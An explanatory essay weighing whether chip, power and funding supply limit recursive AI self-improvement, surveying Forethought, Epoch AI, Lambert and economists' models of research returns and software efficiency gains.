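# Is recursive self-improvement limited by power and chips, and would a million digital Einsteins speed up research?

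## What a self-improvement loop uses, and the two questions

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which are then better at building the next ones. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reserves the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic thinks the trend in its own work points that way "given enough compute", but does not regard the outcome as inevitable. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, uses the term for every stage, including an early one in which people still do almost all of the work, and for cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. The wider usage is more convenient for asking how fast such a loop could run, because it does not presuppose an answer.

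Compute, the condition Anthropic attaches, is the calculation that computer chips perform. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), where one operation is a single addition or multiplication, and they rate chips by how many FLOP they perform per second. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) supposes that the first AI to match top human experts might take 10²⁹ FLOP to train, about a hundred thousand times the roughly 10²⁴ it assigns to human learning. Someone has to manufacture the chips that do this work and supply them with electricity for as long as it lasts. An AI that takes over a researcher's job still needs those chips and that electricity.

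### From an idea to a working model

A new model starts with an idea for improving on the last one, such as a better learning algorithm, better data, or a better way to spread the work across many chips. A full-sized trial is expensive, so researchers first test the idea on a small "toy" model. Engineers then combine the ideas that worked in one large training run. During training, software feeds the model large amounts of text or other data and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers so that its outputs improve. Forethought estimates that this stage takes about three months for a leading model, though later refinements such as fine-tuning take much less time. Safety teams and others then test the model. After that, the model is run to do work, such as repairing a program when a customer asks Claude to, which is called inference.

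A small project by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI's research team, shows this work on a single computer. Karpathy built a chatbot called Nanochat, about as capable as GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI made in 2019. According to the Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*, GPT-2 needed 168 hours of training on 32 of the best chips of its day, and Karpathy matched it in three hours on a single machine with eight chips. After some months of further work, he cut this to just over two hours. In March 2026 he gave the job to an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps. Within about a week, the agent had cut the time to one hour and 39 minutes, 18% less than his best. It chose better starting values for the run and increased how much text the model considers at once. Karpathy found none of the changes especially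 novel, but he had missed them.

Research labour is the thinking, coding and analysis in research, whether people or AI systems do it. In this example, it includes the agent's work in noticing that the model could use a wider stretch of text and rewriting the code. Experiment compute is the compute researchers use to test ideas, such as the trial runs that show whether the wider stretch helps. It excludes the compute used to train the final model or run it. Software progress means gains in what a fixed amount of compute can achieve, from better algorithms, data and training methods. The agent's cut in training time is software progress because it came from changes to the program. The far larger drop since 2019 is only partly software progress, because chips also improved.

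Nanochat also makes the process look a little better than it is. A full training run takes less than two hours, so a mistaken idea wastes little time. With a commercial model, the same mistake could waste months, so a developer has to rely much more on small trials.

AI systems can now do parts of most of the jobs in this chain. In 2025 Forethought listed writing code, analysing research papers and generating training data among the tasks that AI companies already gave to their models, and noted that the models struggled with longer and vaguer assignments. By mid-2026, according to the Hindustan Times article, Joe Spisak, a researcher at the AI company Reflection AI, was saying that a leading model given a rough idea for saving compute could increasingly design the experiment, run it on a toy model and plan how to use the idea at full size. This work takes a person hours and an AI about 30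 minutes. Other jobs, such as negotiating for a collection of undigitised scientific papers, look harder to hand over. As of mid-2026, no model could build its own successor, though large models could build smaller ones unaided.

Unlike the other steps, the large training run involves little human work. Engineers prepare and monitor it, and AI can take on both tasks. The run itself consists of months of calculation on chips, and a better researcher can shorten it only by finding a method that needs less calculation or by getting more chips.

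### Four uses for the same chips

When people did all the research, their thinking cost salaries but used no chips. That is changing. According to The Information, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, has said that the company's researchers will soon spend as much on Codex, its coding assistant, as OpenAI spends on hiring them.

AI companies have to split limited data-centre capacity between paying customers, the training of future models and open-ended research, a point that the Hindustan Times article draws from Helen Toner, who leads the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. When AI systems do the research, the research share divides again, and a developer has four uses for its chips:

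- Running AI researchers. This is inference that the company buys for itself: the chips produce ideas, code and analysis.
- Testing ideas. This is experiment compute, and it covers everything from toy models to trials near full size.
- Training the next model, which ties up a large block of chips for months.
- Serving customers, which is also inference, and which brings in the money for more chips.

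Each hour on a chip can go to only one of these uses. A company that moves chips from experiments to AI researchers gets more ideas but tests fewer of them. If it takes chips from customers, it gives up income. Toner worries about the reverse case, in which strong customer demand leaves less capacity for research in the short term.

Software progress eases the limits on all four uses by letting the same chips do more. In an early example from 2025, AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that designs algorithms, proposed a change to how Google spreads work across its data centres that saved 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing power. It also found faster ways to multiply matrices (the grids of numbers that make up most of a model's arithmetic), which sped up the training of Google's Gemini model by 1%. These gains are small, but they show how research done by AI can recover the compute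 it uses, and the argument over RSI is largely about how much it can recover.

### Where the idea came from

The mathematician I. J. Good set out the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design still better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. His argument leaves out how long each design takes and what it uses up. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* spells out a step that Good left implicit, that each machine designs the next. It also adds the generation time, which is the time from one improved model to the next that it helped to build.

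Eliezer Yudkowsky, to whom the same paper traces the term "recursive self-improvement", gave the idea a stronger form. Yudkowsky (2007) compared it to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement in intelligence leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, intelligence rises sharply until it reaches physical limits. In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky (2008) argued that how fast such an AI improves depends on how many good opportunities for improvement are within reach, how efficiently the AI uses its resources, and how large those resources are. Even in this early account, the resources included computing power and the number of trials.

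Yudkowsky expected a loop of this kind either to level off or to accelerate explosively, with very little room in between. Two of his examples levelled off. A compiler (a program that turns code into machine instructions) can optimise itself once, gain perhaps 50% in speed, and never improve again. Eurisko, an early AI program that modified some of its own rules of thumb, improved for a few rounds and then stalled. If a loop did accelerate, he had weeks or hours in mind. But he was picturing an AI that rewrites its own source code directly. A developer in 2026 has to do a long training run to build many improvements into a new model, so a timescale of hours needs further argument there.

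The picture of a huge staff of digital geniuses is more recent. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, imagined millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, each running at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Thomas Wolf's sceptical response, *The Einstein AI model*, recast it as a country of Einsteins. In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei asked readers to picture 50 million such people appearing at once, this time as a problem for a national security adviser. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, has posed the version closest to RSI by asking how much faster AI would progress if a million AIs, each better than the best human AI researchers, all worked on advancing it.

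Nobody has a staff like that yet. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay on the automation of AI research, predicts that the effective workforce of each leading American AI company will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, which would still fall short of a million. Amodei arrives at millions by assuming that the chips used to train the model will then run copies of it. The assumption is reasonable, but those chips are not training a successor while they run the copies.

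### The two questions

One question is whether the supply of chips and electricity limits the loop. The Hindustan Times gives the simple case that it does. New models still take more compute to train than their predecessors, despite gains in efficiency, so progress has to wait for new data centres.

Another question is whether adding a vast number of excellent researchers would speed up research. Amodei doubts that they would transform the world immediately, because experiments and hardware would limit them. He offers a comparison from economics, in which an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots.

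One question's answer doesn't settle the other's. If chips are scarce, a million brilliant researchers might still speed up research a great deal if they found ways to get more out of each chip or learn more from each experiment. They might add little even when chips are plentiful if research consists mostly of sequential steps, because extra workers cannot begin a step that depends on a result nobody has yet.

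Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson disagreed over a version of this in 2008. Hanson defended simple growth models that combine the number of workers, their hours and the speed of their thinking into a single quantity of labour. Yudkowsky objected that a hundred times as many people would achieve far less than the original group could in a hundred times as many years. He seems to be right, at least about projects with a long chain of dependent steps. This matters for the million Einsteins because copying them only adds workers, while making them think faster adds something like extra years.

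People also use the word "limit" to mean different things. It can mean a ceiling, a level at which progress stops or nearly stops. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats some ceiling as likely, though it may lie many orders of magnitude above the starting point. Forethought guesses, with wide uncertainty, that software could become about a trillion times more efficient before it reaches physical limits. If that is even roughly right, AI could improve far beyond today's systems on a fixed stock of chips.

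AI could improve at a limited speed and still become extremely capable. If each new model takes three months to train, the loop can run at most four times a year, however capable the models become, unless training time shrinks. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows mathematically that capability cannot approach infinity by a fixed date unless the time between generations rapidly approaches zero. Forethought estimates that progress could in theory reach at most about 100 times its recent pace. It measures progress by multiplying the physical compute used in training by the gains from better software. At the maximum pace, that total would double about every day, instead of about every three months as it did recently.

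Shortages may also only slow the start. Forethought describes a gradual scenario in which AI and robots already improve software, design chips and build factories, but progress starts at only about its 2020 to 2024 pace because each step takes time. Progress then accelerates and eventually becomes extremely fast, because the physical limits are so far away. Forethought estimates that a new chip technology takes many months to yield a useful stock of chips, and that a new chip factory takes years to build. The first rounds of self-improvement would therefore run mostly on chips that developers already had or that existing factories could supply.

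## The case that chips and electricity set the pace

Suppose a company's AI has just become good enough to do its researchers' work. The company still has the same data centres as the day before. The hardware argument starts from that fact and has three premises:

1. The first self-improvement loops run on chips that already exist, because AI will be able to write better software well before it can put up a chip factory.
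2. AI researchers, their experiments and the training of the next model all use those chips, and paying customers want them too.
3. More capacity requires new chips, memory, buildings and electricity, which arrive at the speed of construction.

If all of this is true, better and faster AI researchers will soon need more chips than they can get. Research will speed up at first, as the AI makes better use of existing capacity, and then slow to roughly the pace at which new capacity arrives.

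Someone can believe that AI will outperform every human researcher and still accept that chips and electricity set the pace. The newsletter Forward Future points out that human brainpower was the scarce ingredient in better AI for decades, and that RSI automates it. But a faster loop needs more compute, memory and electricity sooner.

Some critics go further and treat better hardware as a condition for RSI. Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, says in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* that a system can't recursively improve itself unless it can also improve its training and hardware and test the results exhaustively in the real world. This seems too strong. Karpathy's agent made Nanochat train faster on unchanged hardware, although a week of such gains is far from a sustained loop. The researchers in China whose September 2026 paper prompted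 the article make the more modest point that self-improvement is not worth pursuing if building and testing each successor costs more than the successor is worth.

### Lambert and the Epoch authors

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models, made this argument in April 2025 in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*. He was responding to *AI 2027*, a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI research speeds up to twice its normal pace and then, within a few years, to as much as 100 times its normal pace, even including the time spent training models. Lambert thought this very unlikely because research could accelerate that much only if it were slowed by nothing but the difficulty of writing code and using chips efficiently. In his experience, much of the research consists of examining data, building intuitions and launching large runs on a hunch.

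He argued that progress had followed the growth of compute too closely to become self-reinforcing. He also doubted that any company would give AI researchers free rein over billions of dollars' worth of compute, because every leading company was short of it and spent most of it on fairly predictable gains for the next model.

Lambert suggested watching whether companies put research ahead of serving customers, as they would if a little more research compute brought much faster progress. He instead expected research to take a shrinking share of compute as data centres multiplied. The test is weaker than it looks, because a company that believed firmly in RSI might still serve its customers first to pay for its next data centre.

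By March 2026 he was putting less weight on hardware. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, accepts that AI models have become central to building AI models, but expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight. He gives three reasons:

- AI agents are good at improving a single measure, while a leading model has to do well on many at once.
- Each extra agent adds less than the one before, because similar models try similar things and people have to supervise them.
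- People decide who gets the compute, and they are unlikely to set aside billions of dollars' worth for AI systems to experiment with alone.

Lambert says that the struggle over compute would by itself have a very minor effect on the rate of improvement. The early gains from AI research come from local optimisations that use less than $1 million of compute a day. His case against a rapid takeoff now depends mainly on the complexity of the work, so it gives the hardware argument only limited support.

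Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes a post by writers at Epoch AI about the case where insight and experiments are complementary, meaning that more of one helps little without more of the other. In that case, they write, acceleration from software "could only last until we become bottlenecked on compute". They add that nobody they know of has a good estimate of how strong this effect is. The bottleneck might therefore appear after software has become ten times more efficient, or only after it has become a million times more efficient. Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, thinks much depends on whether improvements found on small models carry over to large ones.

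### How fast the supply is growing

Epoch AI measures AI chips in H100-equivalents, one being the peak calculating speed of an Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly triple the total a year earlier. Perhaps 12 to 16 million were running, because chips take time to install.

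In October 2026, Epoch AI published a later analysis, by Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You, of the new supply of chips. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, compared with a factor of about six in 2023. Epoch AI also sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may come from a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips.

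Leading developers have expanded faster than the industry as a whole. OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts of data-centre power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. (New York City uses around five gigawatts, based on a comparison in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.) Newer chips do more with each watt, so OpenAI's compute grew faster than its power supply. Epoch AI estimates that it rose from around 100,000 H100-equivalents to 1.7 million in those two years, or about fourfold a year. OpenAI internally forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027.

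The largest single data centres have grown at a similar rate. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record was about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and 760,000 in May 2026, when Meta's Prometheus held it. At that point, Epoch expected Colossus 2, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, to reach 1.1 million in July 2026.

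After that, its schedule shows no new record until October 2027, when a Google DeepMind site should reach two million. Two more sites should reach 3.5 million and 3.7 million within the following three months. The yearly averages don't show waits like this one. A developer that automated its research in early 2027 could spread experiments over several sites, but it might have to wait most of the year for a single site much larger than Colossus 2.

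It would also compete with customers for chips. The world's capacity to run AI models grows about 3.4 times a year, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), while demand for tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, grows about tenfold. The demand figure is uncertain because it relies on rough indicators, such as the number of tokens Google processes. But the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in early 2026, which also suggests that demand is growing faster than supply. A company that moves chips from customers to research therefore gives up more income than it would have a year earlier.

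### Factories, memory, power and money

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. In January 2026 it announced that it would spend up to $56 billion that year on more capacity, and Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that customers were still asking for more. Much of that money won't produce any chips for years, because new factories take that long to build. Second and Ho (2025), in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, expect growth in compute to slow as these waits get longer. Long waits also increase financial risk, since a company must commit money before it knows how capable its next AI will be.

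Memory matters most for running AI. A model writes one token at a time, and at each step the chips read the model's internal numbers from memory. For Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion of these numbers, that is about 500 gigabytes. Each reading can serve many users, but the chips must also read a stored record of each user's text. Epoch AI calculates that while a model is writing, moving this data usually takes longer than the arithmetic. The problem is worst with very long texts, and an AI agent working on a large research project would produce many of them.

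Memory has also become expensive. In May 2026 Epoch AI's Venkat Somala found that it made up nearly two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips. A shortage could explain this, but so could designers putting more memory on each chip. The total speed at which the world's AI chips can read memory is growing by a factor of about 4.1 a year, faster than their computing power. Memory is therefore a major cost of running AI researchers, but it may not be the slowest part of the supply to expand.

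The evidence on electricity is more mixed. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that AI draws tens of gigawatts worldwide in mid-2026, comparable to New York state. The campus Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI. If every large site had to wait years for the grid to expand, the recent growth would be hard to explain.

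Some companies have moved much faster than that. In Epoch AI's records, Colossus 2 had no computing capacity in February 2025 and 280,000 H100-equivalents by October. Prometheus went from zero to 760,000 in under a year. Other sites are slower. Meta's Hyperion had no capacity in December 2024 and should reach its full planned size in January 2028. OpenAI's site in New Mexico had none in August 2025 and still had none six months later, though the records do not include a reason. *Is Almost Everyone Wrong about America's AI Power Problem?* (Ho et al., 2025) argues that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. The fastest sites seem to support this view, at least for companies that can pay for speed.

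Money may be the tighter limit. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. The New Carlisle campus cost about $35 billion. Epoch AI expected the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow, draw on savings or find new investors to keep building at the same rate.

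*Slowdown After 2028*, an online essay, estimates how much growth in AI training compute would slow if funding stopped rising. It puts current growth in the compute available for the largest training runs at about 3.55 times a year, mostly because companies spend more each time. If the trend continued, the chips and buildings for such a run would cost about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. The essay calls the 2028 figure borderline plausible and the 2030 figure probably impossible unless AI becomes far more capable first. If funding stayed flat, compute would grow about 1.4 times a year, only because chips would give more compute per dollar. A tenfold increase would then take almost seven years, compared with less than two at the current rate.

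Epoch AI reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. OpenAI and Anthropic used about 15 to 20% of the AI compute running at the end of 2025, so for now they can grow by taking a larger share. If they start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, they would use about 80% of it within five years. To keep quadrupling after that, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion. Epoch thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. It does not expect progress to stop, because developers would still be adding chips and could do research with those they had.

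The hardware argument therefore depends on when the loop starts. A loop that began in 2027 would probably have a rapidly growing supply of chips, but in 2030 the supply might be growing much more slowly, unless the loop already generated enough revenue to pay for faster construction.

### Can AI speed up the supply of chips?

One reply is that AI can also design better chips and help build more of them, which makes chip supply part of the loop. Forethought separates three feedback loops. The software loop runs on software progress alone. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML (which makes the machines that print advanced chips). In the chip production loop, AI and robots do all the work of making chips, from mining the raw materials to building and running the factories.

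Forethought expects AI to take over these kinds of work in that order. Software work is entirely virtual, and AI companies can generate the training data they need from their own work. Chip research depends more on specialist knowledge that experts pass on to apprentices, and on physical experiments. Production also needs advanced robots, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI. The estimates below are Forethought's, and it describes them as very rough.

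| Feedback loop | Main delay today | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Possible gain before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new leading model | 50% | About a trillion times |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and print a stock of new chips | 65% | About a million times |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | About 100,000 times, using energy captured on Earth |

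A loop accelerates when doubling what goes into it more than doubles what comes out, because each doubling then arrives sooner than the last. Each doubling of research on computer hardware has led to roughly five doublings of the compute that a dollar buys. Forethought expects a lower return if the amount of thinking grows without matching growth in laboratories and equipment, but the return would probably still be more than one doubling. In production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and any improvement in their design raises the return further. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 75% with the software and chip technology loops working together, and at about 90% when the production loop is added. These estimates exclude human obstacles such as regulation and war.

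Electricity does not set a low limit either. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that AI chips use 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity and that this share could perhaps grow a hundredfold. After that, solar power on Earth could supply thousands of times more energy than the economy captures today. Given how quickly companies have been building, they have already used some of the hundredfold increase, but much remains.

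The reply is convincing about the long run but much less so about the first rounds of self-improvement, because AI that designs a better chip still has to wait for someone to make it. The wait depends on what has changed. Factories can often start printing a new chip design immediately, but a better printing machine must first be built and installed, and a new material can take even longer.

Deployment takes time as well. Nvidia announced its Rubin Ultra NVL576 system, which packs hundreds of chips into one unit, for 2027. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware in online forums, expects companies to install most of the units only in 2029, or perhaps late 2028. Most of that wait would remain even if AI had designed the whole system very quickly.

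Forethought argues that AI would shorten the delays too, for example by finding quicker ways to build factories. In its rapid scenario, AI first makes software at least a million times more efficient within months. The resulting systems then improve technology so much that the chip loops start out very fast. This could happen, but it depends on software improving enormously on existing chips, which people who make the hardware argument reject. Someone who doubts that first step has no reason to expect the fast chip loops that follow.

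### How far the argument goes

The argument holds over short periods. If the world's stock of AI chips triples in a year, it grows by about 30% in the three months it takes to train a new leading model. If a developer improves its AI tenfold in those three months, new chips cannot explain much of the improvement unless the developer took them from someone else.

Progress must fall back to the pace of construction only if software gains on a fixed stock of chips soon run out. Lambert's observation that progress has closely followed compute doesn't show that they will. Over the same years, companies also hired more researchers and found better algorithms, so the correlation alone can't show how much each contributed. It also comes from a period when people did nearly all of the research, so it is a poor guide to what a much larger research effort could do with the same chips.

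Far more chips also exist than a research loop currently uses. In Interconnects, Lambert gives the example of Meta, which had 400,000 AI chips and trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 of them, to show that training will always be only part of total compute. But the same numbers mean that Meta could in principle have used 25 times as many chips for training without buying any. Developers can also rent chips from one another. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from Musk's company. These moves are expensive, and a company can make them only until it has no more chips to reassign. Still, such a move could give a new loop a large boost in the months before any new factory opened.

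Data centre construction has been quick, too. At recent growth rates, a developer that had to wait for new data centres would still have six to sixteen times as much compute after two years. OpenAI's compute grew about seventeenfold from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025. Even if self-improvement went no faster than hardware growth, the developer would have several times more compute every year, for as long as investors kept paying for it.

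## The case that better software can outrun a fixed stock of chips

Suppose a company gets no more chips, but its AI can already do all the work of its researchers. If the AI finds a way to run on half as much compute, the same data centre can run twice as many AI researchers. The larger team finds the next improvement sooner, which makes room for still more researchers without a new chip factory or power station. Better training methods add to this by producing a more capable model from the same chips.

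People who hold this view can accept the hardware argument except for its claim that software gains on existing chips will soon run out. If they are right, there could be a software intelligence explosion, in which software improvements alone make AI progress accelerate. The main obstacle is that each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last, so the AI workforce has to grow faster than the difficulty of its work.

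### Ten years of progress in one

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought the idea to a wide audience in 2024. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he imagined a leading AI company replacing its few hundred researchers and engineers with more than 100,000 times as many automated ones. Better algorithms were then increasing what the same compute could achieve by about half an order of magnitude, or roughly threefold, each year. He thought the automated researchers could probably fit ten years of that progress into a year or less, for a total gain of at least five orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100,000.

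The forecast of ten years of progress in one is less demanding than it sounds. It requires only a tenfold speedup from an automated research workforce 100,000 times larger, so it could come true even if most of the extra effort were wasted. It also requires only a faster version of the existing trend, not a runaway loop. But faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the speedup might fade.

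Tom Davidson, now a researcher at Forethought, had already modelled such a loop. According to *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, his earlier report gave a median of 2.9 years for AI to go from readily automating 20% of cognitive tasks to automating all of them, with an 80% confidence range of 0.8 to 12.5 years. That forecast allowed for better chips as well as better algorithms. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), he and Daniel Eth held the chips fixed to see whether software alone could keep the loop going.

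### How returns to research decide the outcome

Eth and Davidson begin with a toy model in which one AI researcher runs on a fixed set of chips and writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to double the AI's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two researchers need three months to write six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write 18, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling.

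If the difficulty rises more gently, from two papers to three and then to four and a half, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months. If the pattern continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months.

Ideas get harder to find as software improves, but each doubling of software efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers that a fixed stock of chips can run. Progress therefore speeds up if each doubling needs less than twice as much research as the last, and slows down if it needs more.

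Eth and Davidson describe this with a single number, r, the returns to research. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles, where cumulative input means all the research that anyone has done so far. If S is software efficiency and Q is cumulative research input, S grows in proportion to Q^r. The condition for acceleration follows in four steps:

1. To double S, researchers must multiply Q by 2^(1/r).
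2. Each doubling of S therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the doubling before it.
3. On a fixed stock of chips, the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to S. After each doubling, they produce research twice as fast.
4. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

If r is exactly 1, this factor is also 1, and software improves at a steady exponential rate. If r is above 1, the factor is below 1 and each doubling takes less time than the one before. The factor is about 0.89 for r = 1.2 and about 1.35 for r = 0.7. The table shows the first five doublings, assuming the first takes 30 days.

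| Software efficiency reaches | Days for this doubling (r = 1.2) | Total days (r = 1.2) | Days for this doubling (r = 0.7) | Total days (r = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the start | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 times | 27 | 57 | 40 | 70 |
| 8 times | 24 | 81 | 54 | 125 |
| 16 times | 21 | 102 | 73 | 198 |
| 32 times | 19 | 121 | 98 | 296 |

A thousandfold improvement takes about six months if r stays at 1.2, but more than four years if it stays at 0.7.

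With r at 1.2, the total never passes 275 days, so the formula predicts infinitely good software within about nine months. That can't happen, because r has to fall towards zero as software approaches its physical limits. The formula also leaves out the time needed to train each new model. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes growth that is faster than exponential but doesn't become infinite by a fixed date.

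Even in the slowing case, progress is fast at first. With r at 0.7, software becomes 32 times more efficient in about ten months. Eth and Davidson very roughly compare this to a year of recent progress at the frontier, which includes gains from new chips and higher spending. So even a loop that eventually fizzles out might replace about a year of growth in the chip supply.

All of these times depend on how long the first doubling takes. Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency was doubling about every six months when they wrote, and they guess that a fully automated workforce would cut this to a month or two. If the first doubling still took six months, every time in the table would be six times as long.

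### What past research says about r

Estimating r requires two growth rates, one for software and one for the research effort behind it. Eth and Davidson base the software rate mainly on language models. Between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed to train a model to a given level halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. The cost of running a model of a given quality has halved about every 3.6 months since November 2021, but cheaper chips and lower profit margins explain some of that decline. They settle on a halving time of about six months for both training and running.

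Research effort is harder to measure, so Epoch AI used the number of researchers in a field as a stand-in. Eth and Davidson collect Epoch AI's central estimates of r for five areas and add their own cruder estimate for algorithms in general.

| Area | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under given limits) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
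| Learning by trial and error from less data | 1.6 |
| Programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The figure for algorithms in general comes from comparing a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year with growth of about 7% a year in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates. Eth and Davidson advise being especially cautious about it. They consider image recognition the most relevant of Epoch's areas, but its estimate ranges from 0.8 to 2.4.

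They then make three adjustments. Better training algorithms combine with other advances, such as better fine-tuning and ways to make a model think faster, which might raise r by up to a factor of two. Software progress also gives AI new abilities that efficiency figures miss, which might raise r by a similar amount. These two adjustments bring their best guess for r to between 1 and 4. The third cuts it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more chips to work with every year.

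More chips helped those researchers in two ways. They could run more and larger experiments (whether better thinking could make up for a shortage of experiments is a separate dispute). They could also find easy improvements at each new scale, because nobody had designed algorithms for models of that size before. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers would lose this source of easy improvements.

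The adjustments are judgements, and together they matter more than the measurements. The final range includes values above and below 1, as the range for image recognition did before any adjustment. This is a weak basis for predicting an explosion or for being sure that software gains will soon run out.

### A loop that exists but is too weak

Many critics accept that AI is helping to improve AI, but think the help is too small for progress to accelerate without more chips or people. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues make this argument most carefully in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). The lead author, Tom Cunningham, works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

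Their central measure is an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Suppose algorithms become 1% more efficient while the number of human researchers and the stock of chips stay the same. The total elasticity is the percentage by which the flow of new improvements then rises. If it rises by more than 1%, progress accelerates by itself. Better algorithms can affect this flow along two paths:

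- Directly. Existing algorithms can make the next improvement easier, by giving researchers something to build on, or harder, because someone has already found the easy ideas. In industries from farming to semiconductors, this path alone has been far too weak to sustain acceleration.
- Through more capable AI. Better algorithms produce a more capable AI, which then finds more improvements. To get the strength of this path, the economists multiply the effect of algorithms on AI capability by the effect of AI capability on new improvements.

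The total elasticity is the sum of the two paths. To quantify the condition, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it into three factors whose product must exceed 1. One is the return to research, which plays the same role as r. The others are how much AI capability rises with algorithmic efficiency and how much research effort rises with AI capability.

Eth and Davidson in effect assume that these last two factors multiply to 1, because in their model AI does all the research, so doubling its efficiency doubles the research effort. Cunningham and colleagues instead estimate what happens now, when people still do much of the work.

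They assume that algorithms and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year, which makes the return to research 1. Each doubling of efficiency would then have to double research effort. In their data, a doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score, so each extra point would have to raise research effort by about 15%. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7.

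The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI raised productivity. Anthropic staff who used a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, said it made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and they note that people's labour is only part of research effort. They conclude that the loop isn't yet sustaining itself, although it appears to be getting stronger.

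The 15% threshold is uncertain because it depends on how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues also list other estimates of that rate, ranging from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. If algorithms improve tenfold a year and research inputs still grow threefold, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so even the rough 9% would be enough. If algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year, the threshold rises to about 18%.

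### Naam's estimate

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction author, was more pessimistic in September 2026, calculating that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects AI to progress very fast by the standards of other technologies, and to become superhuman in fields where a machine can check its own answers, such as formal mathematics. But he doubts there will be runaway progress without a major conceptual breakthrough.

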